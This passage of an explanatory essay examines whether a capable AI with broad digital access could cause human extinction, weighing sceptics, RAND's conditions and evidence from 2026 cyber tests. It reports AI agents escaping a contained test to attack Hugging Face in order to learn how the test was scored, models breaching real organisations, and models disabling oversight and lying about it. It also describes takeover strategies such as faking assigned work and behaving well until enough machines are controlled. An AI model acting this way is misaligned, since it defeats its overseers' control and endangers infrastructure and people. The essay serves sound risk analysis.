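# Whether a highly capable AI with broad access to computer systems could cause human extinction

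## What the question asks, and what killing everyone would take

Computer scientists and philosophers have argued for decades over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures signed a statement asking the world to take the danger as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. *Doomsday tech*, an explainer by the news agency AFP in Prothom Alo, reports that the heads of the leading American AI laboratories were among those who signed.

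The concern is about future systems, especially superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task and that nobody has yet built. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review, found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

An AI is software, and it can directly reach only other software. Digital access is the ability to read, command or alter systems connected to a network, including accounts, money and messages. If a very capable AI had this access to most of the world's computers, it is far from obvious that this would be enough to kill more than eight billion people, most of whom live some distance from anything a computer can move.

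### Why the question became prominent in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reproduces his thread on X, in which he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Both men added that current models pose no such threat. Coxon told CNN that the worst today's systems could do was hack into something and perhaps do a lot of damage to infrastructure.

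The thread drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Some sceptics replied that frightening warnings make AI look powerful, and so worth investing in, just as both companies prepare to sell shares to the public. That charge doesn't fit Coxon well, because he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his equity vested.

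More awkwardly, Coxon admitted that he needed to work on explaining exactly how AI would end humanity, and wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". The Associated Press reported the remark in *How AI could put humanity at risk*, published in the Los Angeles Times. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, dismissed the doomsday arguments as science fiction. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, has said that extinction forecasts are "better understood as prophecies", because each one depends on assumptions that nobody can test. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) is based on his view. Others have tried to explain how it could happen. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*,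 a commentary by a professor in Sydney, ranks five scenarios from the vaguest to the most precise and suggests that the vague ones are also the least probable.

The lack of a scenario is weak evidence either way. Coxon may have trouble describing a method because there is none, or because a much more capable system would find one that he cannot. But nobody can check a claim that comes without steps, so it seems reasonable to ask for them.

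### Extinction and the outcomes that people mistake for it

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, supported Coxon with a post about human extinction or "similarly bad" outcomes. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reprinted part of the post. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Sebastian Benthall (2026) asked which outcomes are similarly bad, which is a fair complaint. Axios found that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society.

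Extinction is the death of every human, or of so many that the survivors cannot sustain the species. According to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the whole range of environments that people inhabit, and people would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it adequately.

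Civilizational collapse is the loss of states, industry and most of the population, with survivors who could rebuild. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Whole societies collapsed, but the peoples of the Americas did not die out. If the same share of humanity died today, 830 million people would remain. So an argument that AI could cut off electricity and food for most of the world supports only the claim that AI could cause collapse. Anyone who claims it could cause extinction must also explain how the remaining people would die.

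Disempowerment is a lasting condition in which humans are alive but no longer decide what happens to them. It need not involve any deaths, so someone can expect it and still doubt that anybody would die of it. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux worries about a "slow-moving catastrophe" that wears down institutions and people's agency, and he thinks this could happen without any superintelligence. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, similarly argues that people hand over more and more power to AI as it automates more of the economy.

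Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might within months be able to take over the internet through a botnet, a network of bots linked by malicious software. If nobody could remove the swarm, that would be a loss of control. The Associated Press put the potential damage at billions of dollars, with chaos and some loss of life, which is far less than human extinction.

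AI could also cause extinction without humans losing control of it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make an anthrax weapon and carried out nerve agent attacks, hoped to kill all of humanity except its own several thousand members. A perfectly obedient AI would be dangerous in the hands of such a group because it would do what the group asked, so proof that laboratories can control their systems would not settle whether AI could cause extinction.

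There is, however, a serious argument that loss of control would eventually lead to extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) points out that conquerors seldom need to kill many people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. The Observatory argues that an AI that had gained control in this way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Dutch case supports the point about gaining control much better than the point about extinction, because the occupation did not wipe out the Dutch and ended after five years. Control would lead to extinction only if the new ruler either wanted everyone dead or did not mind it, and also had no further need of their labour.

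Sources add to the confusion by defining "existential risk" differently. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in a RAND report on global catastrophes, use it to mean extinction. The definition that ÓhÉigeartaigh takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom also covers a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and Boudreaux, quoted in The Debrief, would include a world in which people no longer engage in meaningful activity. "Global catastrophe" is an even looser term, with one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths, or about 0.12% of the people now alive.

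### Could it, would it, and how likely is it

Even people who agree on the outcome tend to mix up three questions. The first is whether an AI would be capable of killing everyone, either deliberately or as a result of something else it did. The second is whether an AI would ever do this, which is a question of motive or the lack of one. The third is how probable extinction by AI is, and answering it means combining the answers to the first two with the chance that somebody builds such a system at all.

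Any airline pilot could crash the plane, but people board because they have good evidence about what pilots want and how often planes crash. There is no such record for a superintelligence, which is why it matters so much whether one could cause human extinction. A firm "no" would make the questions of motive and probability moot, while a "yes" would leave both open. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% answers the probability question, but it also reflects some view about capability and motive that the number alone doesn't show.

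Benthall uses a formula from risk analysis, R = H × E × V, where R is risk, H is the probability of the hazard, E is the value of whatever is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. Whether an AI could cause human extinction is largely a question about V. But when the exposure is all human life until the sun burns out, E is so large that R looks alarming even if nobody has a decent estimate of H or V.

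### The arithmetic of survivors

The number of people alive, about 8.3 billion, is itself an obstacle to extinction.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 million |
| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.99994% | about 5,000 |

Vermeer points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a disease with 99.99% lethality would leave more than 800,000 people alive. For fewer than 5,000 to remain, no more than about one person in 1.7 million could survive.

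The figure of 5,000 is roughly in line with Vermeer's claim that a minimal population of "a few thousand people" could eventually revive the species. His essay doesn't explain how he arrived at that number, so it is better read as an order of magnitude than as a limit. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that more recent evidence makes it unlikely that the Toba supervolcano eruption 74,000 years ago nearly wiped humans out, as researchers once thought, so it probably isn't a natural test of recovery from very small numbers. Survivors' prospects also depend on where they are. Five thousand people in one fertile valley have much better prospects than a thousand families of five who will never meet.

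The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact number. If the true minimum were 50,000, the required death rate would be about 99.9994%, and if it were 500, about 99.999994%. On Vermeer's figure, Aum Shinrikyo's plan might not have counted as extinction even if it had been carried out in full. What happens to survivors over time could matter more. According to the RAND study on which Vermeer's essay draws, even a viable remnant might face a high risk of extinction, because a small population without a functioning society is far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

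Dispersal is the other obstacle. Suppose that 1,000 isolated communities outlive the initial disaster, and that each has a 99% chance of dying out afterwards. If their fates are independent, the probability that every one of them dies out is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

If each community had a 99% chance of dying, ten would survive on average. Raising that chance to 99.9% raises the probability of extinction to about 37%, so the probability of extinction depends heavily on the last fraction of a per cent.

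The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the communities' fates are independent, meaning that the fate of one gives no information about the fate of another. That may be roughly true when survival depends on local luck, such as a good harvest or a clean well, but not when something is looking for the survivors. A search method that finds one hidden settlement will probably find others like it. If all the communities survive or die together, the probability of extinction is 99%, the same as for a single community. The same risk to each community can therefore mean a 0.004% or a 99% risk to the species, depending on how closely the communities' fates are linked.

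A pursuer can also try again. If a second, independent attempt again has a 99% chance of destroying each remaining community, a given community's chance of surviving both attempts falls to one in 10,000, and the probability that nobody survives rises to about 90%. But survivors would try to protect themselves. Vermeer expects communities to isolate themselves during a species-ending pandemic, and he regards reaching them as the key limitation on any such plan. The pursuer would also have to keep operating in a world where most of the people who run power stations and repair machines are dead.

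### RAND's hypothesis and its four conditions

Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. The three, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They had reasoned that humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have.

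*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines in detail how an AI might exploit three dangers commonly regarded as existential: nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. It counts only the death of every human as extinction, not societal collapse, and it considers whether an AI that tried would succeed, leaving motive aside. The paper finds no plausible route to extinction through nuclear weapons but cannot rule one out through disease. It treats the mass release of powerful greenhouse gases as a potential refutation of its hypothesis that no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, though the part AI would play in such a release remains unclear.

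One good counterexample would disprove a hypothesis of this form. Failing to find one shows only that three researchers did not find it among the methods they examined. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to disprove, since a scenario that only might work is not enough. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that a future AI would have no reason to confine itself to these three methods, and that the researchers were in effect trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than they are. A reader of the Observatory's essay replied that even a rogue superintelligence would have a limited set of tools. RAND concedes part of the objection in its study, acknowledging that a capable adversary would realistically combine several methods.

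The more durable product of the study is probably its list of what an AI would need in order to succeed:

1. Control of key physical systems. The AI must be able to act through cyber-physical systems, that is, equipment such as a power grid, factory or robot whose physical action computers direct.
2. The ability to persuade and deceive people, so that they help with the work and do not discover its purpose until it is too late.
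3. Survival without human support. Society would start to fall apart before everyone was dead, and the AI would still have to hunt down or outlast the remainder.
4. The objective of causing extinction.

Vermeer claims that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but not that an AI with all four would succeed. He thinks it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to.

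Two of RAND's four conditions can be disputed. The objective concerns what an AI would do, while the other three concern what it could do. RAND includes it because none of the scenarios its team studied could happen by accident, but ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a different possibility, in which an AI remakes the Earth's environment for its own purposes and people die because it is indifferent to them. The third condition also looks less strict if an AI takes control before killing everyone, as the Observatory expects, since an AI that already ruled could keep human workers until very late in the process. Still, an AI without the means to cause extinction would not threaten the species whatever it wanted, which is a good reason to examine the means before the motive.

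Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions would probably give too low a figure, because the abilities are unlikely to be independent. A system that plans well enough to take over a chemical plant unnoticed would probably also be good at deceiving the people who work there. Four conditions at 50% each would come to about 6%, but treating them as independent repeats the mistake about the isolated communities.

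## What full access to computers gives an AI and what it leaves out

RAND put control of physical systems on its list because software cannot hurt anyone by itself. An AI with unlimited digital access could read every message on a connected server, move money and impersonate almost anyone, but those actions alone would not kill anyone. Many sceptics think that even complete access to the world's computers would not let an AI kill everyone, because most of what it would need lies outside the network. They are partly right, but their point is narrower than they usually think.

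### The argument that access is not enough

Rowan Callahan's 2023 essay *Why AGI Will Not directly lead to the destruction* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It compares a superintelligence to a prisoner tied to a pole while flesh-eating beetles climb up from the ground. The prisoner knows the species and what would repel it, but dies anyway because both hands are tied. Callahan thinks a superintelligence would be just as helpless, because power comes from threats of violence in the real world and any harm to people has to go "through the filter of physical reality".

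In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Software can kill only through physical systems or through people.
2. Many of the systems that could kill on a large scale are off the network or need human hands to work.
3. People can disconnect machines and live without them.
4. Therefore digital access alone does not yield extinction.

Hardly anyone disputes that software can kill only through physical systems or people. Writers who think AI could defeat humanity also rely on this premise. People disagree about what an AI could reach and how humans could respond.

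Callahan's main examples of things out of reach are nuclear arsenals and new diseases. Callahan reasons that NATO's members have probably wanted to hack other countries' nuclear weapons for at least six decades, so cleverness is unlikely to be enough and an attacker would need a human spy. The lack of any known success is some evidence for this, although a state that had succeeded would be unlikely to say so. Nobody can work out by thought alone what a new virus would do. Even the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had to run many smaller experiments and often got results they did not expect. Experiments take equipment, materials and time, and intelligence can only partly replace them.

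Callahan is equally doubtful that an AI could get people to do physical tasks for it. To learn how to manipulate them, it would have to wait for their responses, and meanwhile governments and spam filters would detect its attempts. If it did gather followers who wanted mass death, they would be much like the terrorist cells that governments already hunt.

Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, gave the usual answer to warnings about AI from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, which is that people would turn the computers off. "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" he asked, in a remark that Scientific American reprinted. Living without computers would be much harder than turning them off, since they now help to deliver food, water and medicine to most of the world, and a great many people might die. But humanity would avoid extinction if some people survived. By Vermeer's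 figure, a few thousand would be enough, and far more people than that already farm, herd or fish with little help from computers.

An AI might be able to cause human extinction using only the systems it can reach, so the fact that many lethal systems are disconnected does not quite rule it out. A sceptic needs to show that no combination of networked systems would be enough. The only way to find out is to go through the systems an AI could reach and assess how much each would help it cause extinction.

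The word "alone" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the AI only ever uses software, which makes the conclusion trivially true because such an AI never touches anybody. Or it could mean that the AI starts out with only its access to computers, in which case the conclusion makes the substantial claim that the AI could never get what it lacks. Callahan defends this second claim.

Callahan concludes that AGI would not directly kill more than 5% of humanity, or about 415 million people, which would rule out both extinction and civilizational collapse caused directly by an AI. But the AI in the essay is fairly weak. Callahan assumes that it has the combined intelligence of the Manhattan Project, a supercomputer and an internet connection, but no direct link to weapons such as drones, and that it starts out no more able than a large research organisation. Callahan puts the chance that such a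 system could kill or control everyone at one in a million at most, but does not derive the number. Much of this would not apply to a superintelligence that had already broken into most of the world's computers. The point about experiments would still apply, at least in part, because a cleverer researcher may need fewer experiments but still has to wait for the results.

### What a network reaches and what it does not

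How much an AI could do with digital access depends on which systems it can reach and what would still have to happen in the physical world.

| | What digital access gives | What has to happen off the network |
|---|---|---|
| Money and accounts | Payments, purchases, contracts, rented servers | Somebody has to deliver what the money buys |
| Messages | Orders, lies, offers and threats to anyone with a connected device | The recipient has to act |
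| Industrial controllers (the computers that run pumps, valves and switches) | Commands to start, stop or change settings | The equipment can do only what its design allows, and staff may take over by hand |
| Laboratories that take remote orders | Requests for materials or experiments | Staff or machines have to do the work, and staff may refuse |
| Connected robots and vehicles | Movement, and the use of whatever tools they carry | Somebody has to charge, repair and supply them |
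| Isolated weapons systems | Nothing directly | Somebody with physical access has to cooperate or make a mistake |
| Manual trades, such as repairing a power line | Work orders at most | A skilled person has to go and do it |
| Scattered people without connected devices | Very little | Something or someone has to find them |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an AI's access and its permissions. Access is the set of channels through which an AI can affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are what its owners authorise it to do, such as running code, opening accounts or making payments. The report also considers criticality, the importance of the systems the AI deals with. A customer service chatbot and an AI that manages cloud servers may both be online, but the chatbot cannot create new computing resources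 for itself.

An AI that had broken into most of the world's computers could do whatever their rightful users are authorised to do, which at a bank or a power company is a great deal. It would still be limited by what the connected equipment can do. A connected gauge may let an intruder read the pressure in a tank but not change it, and a valve can only open and close. Internet-connected devices range from thermometers to fleets of lorries, so the number of them is a poor guide to how many people they could kill.

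On the other hand, the off-network items in the table are less isolated than they look. The staff of an isolated weapons site still have phones, bank accounts and families. Workers in many warehouses pick whatever items appear on a screen, and drivers worldwide follow navigation apps. An intruder could redirect these people by changing what their screens display, without having to persuade them of anything. Misdirecting parcels is far from causing human extinction, but the example shows that a task can require people's labor without requiring their consent.

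### Hired hands, and a hostile planet with an internet connection

The best-known reply to the sceptics starts from the top two rows of the table. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who want to take down civilization but can act on Earth only through the internet. Karnofsky thinks we should worry about them, and therefore also about a large population of AIs without bodies. Such AIs could make money by trading or research. They could also use promises, deception or blackmail to recruit human allies, who could rent servers and buy property that would officially belong to humans.

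Karnofsky also estimates how large the population might be. He supposes an AI that can do anything a person can do when working remotely, and bases its costs on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training the AI takes 10^30 floating-point operations, which are the basic steps of computer arithmetic, and running one copy takes 10^14 of them per second. The computing power that went into training could therefore run the AI for

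10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough for some 300 million copies working for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population, before any of them has earned money to pay for more. The result is sensitive to the inputs, and if a copy cost ten times as much to run there would be only 30 million of them. But this version of the argument does not need superintelligence. It needs AIs about as able as skilled people, in very large numbers, that coordinate with each other against us. Karnofsky simply assumes the coordination, because he wants to know whether an attack would succeed before asking why anyone should expect one.

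The comparison with another planet overstates how safe the AIs would be, because they run in data centres on Earth that somebody could switch off. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for them, but he expects that a large population of AIs would still find somewhere safe to run, either on property that human allies had bought or on a company's own servers, where the AIs would fake the work they were supposed to be doing. The comparison also understates how much physical equipment the AIs would control, because Karnofsky expects companies and armies to hand them factories and military drones for the benefits of using AI, which nobody would do for a hostile planet.

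*Memetic Judo #2* credits Karl von Wendt with the argument that if an AI could not change the world much without a body, neither could a dictator, since he cannot invade another country on his own. This is a good answer to the idea that power requires physical strength, but it is a weaker guide to what an AI could do. A dictator takes over a state that already has an army, police and people who are used to obeying, and the argument does not explain how an AI would get these. No dictator has found subordinates who would help to kill everyone, including themselves and their children, so an AI would have to hide the purpose of the work from the people doing it or finish without them.

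*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has separate headings for "AI Is Just Software" and "AI Has No Body", which is a sensible distinction. An AI without a body can get people to do physical tasks for it, paid or unpaid, but it is still software and runs only as long as something keeps the chips powered and cool.

Karnofsky's reply refutes the idea that a system is safe from an AI because it needs people to operate it, since an AI that has money and can send messages can hire people or mislead them. This answers half of the premise that some systems are out of reach. The other half survives in a weaker form. An isolated weapons system still has no connection to attack, and the reply shows only that an AI would have to get in through its staff. Karnofsky accepts that software can kill only through physical systems or people. He barely addresses the premise that people can disconnect machines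 and live without them, beyond suggesting that a few data centres might be hard to find and harder to attack.

Karnofsky's argument also covers more than extinction. By "defeat" he means that we could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". If billions of people lived on under guard, that would count as defeat, but it would be disempowerment rather than extinction. Someone could accept everything in his essay and still think that an AI would never manage to kill the last few thousand people.

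The sceptics are right that digital access would not let an AI cause human extinction, unless the AI could use that access to acquire physical means of killing everyone.

An AI that wanted an army of robots might find it hard to build one in secret, even with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. In most developed countries it would need permits for a large factory, and local authorities would want to know who was in charge and what the factory was for. The workers would also start to wonder what they were building. A remote island would have no officials, but it would also have no port or airfield, and a government would probably notice the deliveries. If the AI spread the work over thousands of small workshops, it might collect plenty of small arms, but heavy equipment needs large plants. All of this would take years, and the project would become harder to keep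 secret the longer it went on.

Karnofsky replies that the AIs may not have to build the army themselves. If companies and governments produce large numbers of robots and armed drones for their own reasons, and have AI systems run them, then the AIs only have to behave well until there are enough machines to take over with. I think whether people give AIs this control matters more than whether AIs have bodies. An AI that was given control of the machines would avoid most of the obstacles that the sceptics describe, which apply to one that had to create its physical means in secret. Which situation an AI would be in depends largely on what people choose to connect and automate over the coming years, so nobody can settle the question by thinking about intelligence.

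An AI that relied on hired people would also lose its ability to pay and contact them as people died and services failed. Money works only while there are shops and banks, and messages arrive only while there is power and someone to read them. This weakness matters more for extinction than for conquest, because digital access would be most useful at the start of an attempt to kill everyone and least useful at the end, when the remaining people would be the hardest to reach through a network.

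### What AI systems have already done on networks

Both sides of this argument assume that an AI could break into computers, and tests in 2026 supported that assumption. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AI completed all 32 steps in three of ten runs in April and six of ten in May.

Ten runs is a small sample. If the true success rate had been the same in April and May, an improvement at least this large would still occur by chance about 18% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). The improvement is probably less important than the fact that AI could complete the attack at all.

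If all the steps were equally hard and one failure ended a run, an AI that finished 32 steps 60% of the time would have a success rate of about 98.4% per step, because 0.984^32 ≈ 0.6. At that rate, it would finish a 320-step plan only about 0.6% of the time. This rough estimate is too low, because an AI can often retry a failed step. Still, a plan to take over physical systems around the world would have far more than 32 steps, and many of them would allow only one attempt.

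In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. It meant to keep them isolated. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, seemingly mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

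Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during tests that went back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company had misconfigured the tests, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

These cases show that an AI may not stay where its makers put it. In both, a leading laboratory was running what it believed was a contained test, and AI got into computers it had no permission to use. But the four organisations have a very small share of the world's computers, and the known effects were on data and software. Neither incident tested the step from access to computers to physical harm, which is the subject of Callahan's argument.

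### Whether present systems could escape human control

In February 2026, before these incidents, Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI could not cause loss of control. They found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level required. They counted a scenario as loss of control only if an AI operated outside anyone's control and regaining control was impossible or extremely costly. An AI would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position that gave it the opportunity.

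The review found mixed evidence on whether AI systems have the abilities that loss of control would require. In one laboratory study, models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. A model also copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. But models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves in realistic conditions, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require. Agents lost track of long tasks and often failed to adapt to unexpected events. Loss of control would take several of these abilities together, over a long period and in the real world, which the review judged to be beyond current systems.

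Some of the review's evidence is already dated. The replication results it charts come from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. The review also reports that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR has since put the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though by a looser standard that requires success in only half of attempts. The review observes that misbehaving models typically fail in basic ways or get caught, which only partly fits the Hugging Face attack. Somebody caught the agents only after they had broken in, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to them. The review's central judgment still holds, since OpenAI was able to act against its agents once it knew about them.

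*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a later assessment published in August 2026, also states that current capabilities are insufficient for loss of control, but it cites the International AI Safety Report for this, so it adds no independent support. It does point out that people could deliberately cause loss of control by releasing a highly autonomous AI, which would then not need to escape.

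In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published in October, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) independently assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including deception, persuasion and self-preservation. Three members of the team separately rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Their overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not a probability, and means that there is some supporting evidence but it has serious flaws.

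Uuk and colleagues gave six of the eight properties the same grade. They graded autonomous replication, an AI's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running, as "speculative" because one of the two studies found evidence for it and the other found evidence against it. They graded situational awareness, which includes an AI's ability to tell when people are testing it, as "weakly implausible". That grade is hard to reconcile with Bengio and colleagues' statement that leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably. The mid-2025 cutoff for the models Uuk and colleagues looked at may partly explain the difference, and they say this grade would change under more lenient scoring.

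Their definition of loss of control is also much looser. It requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, and the Hugging Face attack arguably met that standard for a few days. The two assessments therefore disagree partly because they use different definitions.

None of the 19 studies got the top rating for whether its results would hold in the real world, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible study of the most dangerous abilities ever could. Researchers can't responsibly release an AI onto the internet to see whether it spreads, for example. The July incidents accidentally provided some of the missing evidence about hacking and coordination between agents, but none about whether an AI can keep itself running while people try to remove it. Without that ability, an AI would soon lose any access it had gained.

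## Damage through power grids, water systems and connected robots

Human hackers have already used access to computers to cause physical damage several times. Whether an AI could cause extinction this way depends on how far the damage could spread and whether people could repair it before they ran out of water and food.

### How an intrusion becomes a shortage

Power stations, waterworks and factories usually have an office network, which staff use for email and billing, and a separate control network, which links the control room to the machines. Engineers call the equipment on the control network operational technology. An intruder typically gets into the office network first and then has to find a way into the control network, because only a command sent there can stop a pump or open a switch. Some sites connect their controllers directly to the internet, which makes the controllers easier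 to reach.

Stopping a machine is much easier than breaking it, and the effects are much easier to reverse. The best-known attack to break machines is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that targeted the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. It destroyed between 10% and 20% of them, according to *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019), a review of the evidence on long blackouts, but probably disrupted the programme only briefly.

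In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers went to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The 2019 review attributes the limited damage to the grid not being fully automated. That protection is disappearing as American power companies spend more than $1.4 billion a year replacing manually operated equipment with computerised equipment. A utility that has done this everywhere may have no switches left to close by hand.

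Attacks in the summer of 2026 reached more places but did little lasting harm. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) reported that attackers had hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, and that utilities in at least seven states had suffered disruption, including flooding and loss of pressure. Untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes when pressure drops (Engadget, *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US*, 2026). Some utilities told residents to boil their water and switched to manual operation. US officials suspect Iran. The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, so the Minnesota attack reached about 0.02% of them.

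In July, hackers shut down a British power plant for four days. A government source quoted in Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* called the plant "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity", and the shutdown did not noticeably affect the national electricity supply.

An accident has blacked out a whole country, but no cyberattack has yet done so. On 28 April 2025, a chain of voltage surges cut power to most of mainland Spain and Portugal. Engineers restarted the grid using hydroelectric plants and connections to France and Morocco, and nearly everyone had electricity again by the next morning. A worldwide attack would leave no working neighbouring grids to help, although many hydroelectric plants can start without outside power.

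These attackers each hit a limited number of sites, which people repaired. An AI with access to most of the world's computers could hit far more sites at once and hit them again whenever they came back online. Thousands of utilities buy their controllers from the same few manufacturers, so an attack that works on one utility may well work on many others. The American water attacks targeted a single manufacturer's controllers. The obvious defence is to disconnect the controllers and run the plant by hand, and the FBI advised utilities to stay able to do this. A repeated attack would therefore do the most harm where manual controls no longer exist or nobody remembers how to use them.

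The damage would last much longer if an AI could destroy large transformers, which make it possible to send electricity over long distances. Manufacturers build most of them to order, and the wait in normal times is one to two years for an American-made one and nearly three for an import, according to the 2019 review. After a worldwide attack, the factories that make them might have no power either. But no publicly known cyberattack has destroyed a large transformer, and the review's worst cases involve nuclear explosions, solar storms or physical sabotage. Software can break some machines, as Stuxnet did, but that doesn't mean it can break every machine that matters.

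### AI on industrial equipment in 2026

People carried out, or are suspected of carrying out, all of those attacks, and nobody has publicly attributed any of them to AI. Several tests in 2026 measured whether AI could carry out similar attacks.

The consulting firm Booz Allen built a network in its Virginia laboratory to stand in for a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. It gave AI models the network's boundaries but no engineering documents. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight of the firm's goals. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the final test, a model took over the robotic arm and moved it. In another test, a model found that one gateway gave access to 14 devices, including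 every programmable controller it had identified, and that it could alter what operators saw while it sent commands.

The models mostly did things that a skilled engineer could have done, but much faster and without a team of specialists. Human staff approved each action before it had any physical effect, so the test does not show what the models would have done unsupervised. Some protections also worked. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and on one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and so may benefit from alarming results, though the movement of a robotic arm would be hard to fake.

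The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on Cooling Tower, a simulated seven-step industrial attack. Claude Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result doesn't show what it could do with the industrial ones. In May, a newer version completed the attack in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

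Planning an attack seems to be easier for AI than carrying one out. The security company Frenos found that three leading commercial models produced workable plans to attack water and power systems in about 90% of attempts, as Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports. However, Frenos gave the models information about the targets, and the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have.

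A real attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in a series of break-ins at Mexican government organisations, including a water utility that serves the Monterrey area. Claude identified a system connected to the utility's operations as a potentially critical target without being told to look for one. The attempt to get from there to the water controls failed, according to the security firm Dragos, whose findings appear in WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

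A much more capable AI could therefore probably break into many power and water companies. But an outage would have to last months to kill a large part of the population, and none of these tests involved keeping a plant out of action that long while its staff tried to restart it.

### How many people a long blackout could kill

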